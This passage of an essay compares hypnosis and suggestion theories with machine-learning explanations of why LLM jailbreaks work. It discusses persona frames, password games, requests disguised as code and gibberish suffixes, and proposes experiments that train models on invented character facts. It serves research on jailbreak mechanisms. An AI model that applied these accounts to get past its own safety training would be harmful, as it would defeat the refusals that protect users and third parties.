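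Human norms depend on the sample too. According to *Hypnosis in psychotherapy, psychosomatics and medicine*, high scorers on a five-item scale were more common among people at a hypnosis congress than among patients. But a tester can at least say which people took part. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that researchers usually treat one or more models with varied prompts as a population. Some of the variation then comes from the prompts rather than from differences between subjects.

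*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) objects more broadly that a psychological test is calibrated on a particular human population, and its scores may not mean the same thing outside that population. The paper calls it an "ontological error" to interpret a model's score as strong evidence of a human-like trait. A model could pass eight of the twelve Stanford suggestions, and that score might mean nothing. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* more cautiously argues that researchers have to test whether a trait means the same thing in models as in people, and cites evidence that key factors in one personality test may be absent from models.

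Both criticisms apply to scales copied from people. They don't rule out a scale built from harmless rules and checked on models, which is close to what *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* recommends. A fixed version of a model might well have a stable tendency to break rules inside frames, but we would need separate evidence that this tendency has anything in common with human suggestibility.

### Subjects who have read the script

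Orne's simulators were a useful control because he had good evidence that they didn't respond to hypnosis. No group of models can serve as an equivalent control. Their training text includes descriptions of hypnosis, so they can describe a floating arm or speak as a hidden observer on request, and researchers have no independent way to tell models that respond to suggestion from models that imitate a response. This is the biggest problem for theories of dissociation, because they require a real separation of mental processes, which a model could imitate convincingly without having.

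A model may reproduce the result of a classic experiment because the result was in its training data. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) made small changes to the wording of test items that greatly changed their meaning. The models' answers then differed notably from people's, even for CENTAUR, a model trained on human responses to psychology experiments. Different models also gave very different answers to new items. Agreement with people on a well-known item is therefore weak evidence that a model and a person are doing the same thing.

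Human volunteers have also heard about hypnosis, and Orne worked around this by inventing a false sign of it. Researchers could go further with models, because they could train one from scratch, as Tice and colleagues did, on text that leaves out everything about hypnosis, while nobody could raise a human volunteer to know so little about it. Training such a model would be expensive, and filtering would probably miss some indirect descriptions.

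### What machine learning explains without hypnosis

Hypnosis theory is one of many ideas from human psychology that researchers have applied to language models. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human terms for language models are widespread and increasing. They accept that the assumptions behind these terms are often useful, but argue that these assumptions can keep researchers from trying other approaches. Marks and colleagues defend using human terms for the Assistant, as a character whose beliefs and preferences help to predict its behaviour, but are wary of applying them to the network. For jailbreaks, the practical question is whether hypnosis theory adds anything to explanations that don't use it.

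*Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) proposes the best-known of those explanations, which is that safety training fails in two ways. Competing objectives arise when a model's capabilities and safety goals conflict. In the password game, helping the player finish the story conflicts with keeping the secret, and a prompt can give the first goal more weight. Mismatched generalisation occurs when safety training doesn't extend to an area in which the model is capable. For example, a model might have practised keeping passwords only in ordinary conversation but learned from thousands of novels how characters betray secrets.

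A persona frame could cause both failures at once. It gives the model an instruction to follow and moves the request into fiction, which refusal training may cover poorly.

Wei and colleagues used the two ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on every unsafe request in a set taken from the models' own safety evaluations. This is good evidence that the ideas help find weaknesses, but weaker evidence that each attack worked for the proposed reason. The explanation also shares a fault with Sarbin's, because after almost any successful jailbreak, someone can name an objective that outweighed safety or an area that safety training didn't cover.

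Later work has kept both ideas. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) presents further evidence for mismatched generalisation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines both ideas by considering which areas of language a model's training covered, but still describes the reasons for some failures as poorly understood.

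Measurements inside models have made the distinction more precise in some cases and less clear in others. When Chua and colleagues disguised requests as code, Llama's harmfulness signal disappeared, as one would expect if safety training had not covered that kind of text. In persona jailbreaks, the signal remained but the model didn't refuse. Another objective may have outweighed refusal, or the model may never have learned to connect harm with refusal in fiction. Wei and colleagues' categories are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

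They also argued that larger models alone would not fix these failures, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Later results vary by type of attack. The larger Llama resisted a roleplay wrapper better than the smaller one did, but was worse at resisting requests disguised as code.

### Jailbreaks with no character at all

Some jailbreaks add a string of meaningless text to a request. The string assigns no role, describes no situation and sets up no expectation, so role-taking, context framing and expectancy can't explain why it works. No social theory can therefore explain all jailbreaks.

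Marks and colleagues face the same difficulty, because it is hard to believe that a model represents the Assistant as someone who becomes more compliant after reading gibberish. They think gibberish strings exploit bugs in the network, so that the network still simulates the Assistant, but badly. They compare this to changing a character's behavior by getting the story's author drunk.

Jailbreaks that use meaningless strings limit the scope of a social theory but don't refute it for persona frames. Similarly, nitrous oxide can make people more responsive to suggestion, but hypnosis researchers still think expectations matter. The strings do suggest that some persona frames may work partly by triggering a bug, through unusual length or format rather than through the character. Researchers could check this by comparing a persona with scrambled text made from the same words.

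### Predictions that could tell the accounts apart

Hypnosis theory adds something only where it predicts a result that competing objectives and mismatched generalisation don't, and many of the results it predicts also follow from those two explanations. For instance, Spanos's theory implies that the scenario and instructions around a request should matter even without a persona. Competing objectives would produce the same effect, since instructions strengthen the model's tendency to help.

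The predictions below are better candidates.

| Prediction | Theory | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Characters equally far from the Assistant differ in harmful answers according to their reputations | Role-taking | Lu and colleagues' angel and demon fit it |
| A made-up fact about a character changes whether the model refuses when playing it | Role-taking | Berglund and colleagues tested a character's language, not its refusals |
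| Changing a model's forecast of its own refusal changes the refusal | Response expectancy | No direct test |
| A hidden reviewer reports more or less harm depending on what it has heard about itself | Role-taking, against Hilgard | No direct test |

The comparison's clearest success is the contrast Lu and colleagues found between the angel and the demon. Neither of Wei and colleagues' failure modes predicts it without an added assumption about what models know of such characters. But Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, which they arrived at by thinking about text prediction, predicts it too. Sarbin had the idea long before, but a researcher who had never heard of him could have made the same prediction.

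A made-up fact about a character would test role-taking more fairly than a famous demon, because it would separate the character's reputation from everything else in the prompt. For the password game, researchers could invent two orders of castle guards. They would train half the models on documents saying that the first order always reveals its secrets, and the other half on documents saying this of the second, so that the orders' names couldn't explain the result. Each model would then play a member of each order, with otherwise identical instructions. If the models gave up the password more often when playing the order they had learned was indiscreet, role perception would have changed how well they kept their rules. This result would support the persona selection model as much as Sarbin's theory.

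Kirsch's expectancy theory predicts that a model's forecast of its own behaviour affects whether it refuses, and this prediction is harder to derive from other theories. The standard explanation, based on competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, gives no reason for the forecast to matter if the model's training stays the same and the prompts are equally easy to imitate. If changing the forecast under those conditions changed whether the model refused, Kirsch's theory would have predicted something about models that the standard explanation did not.
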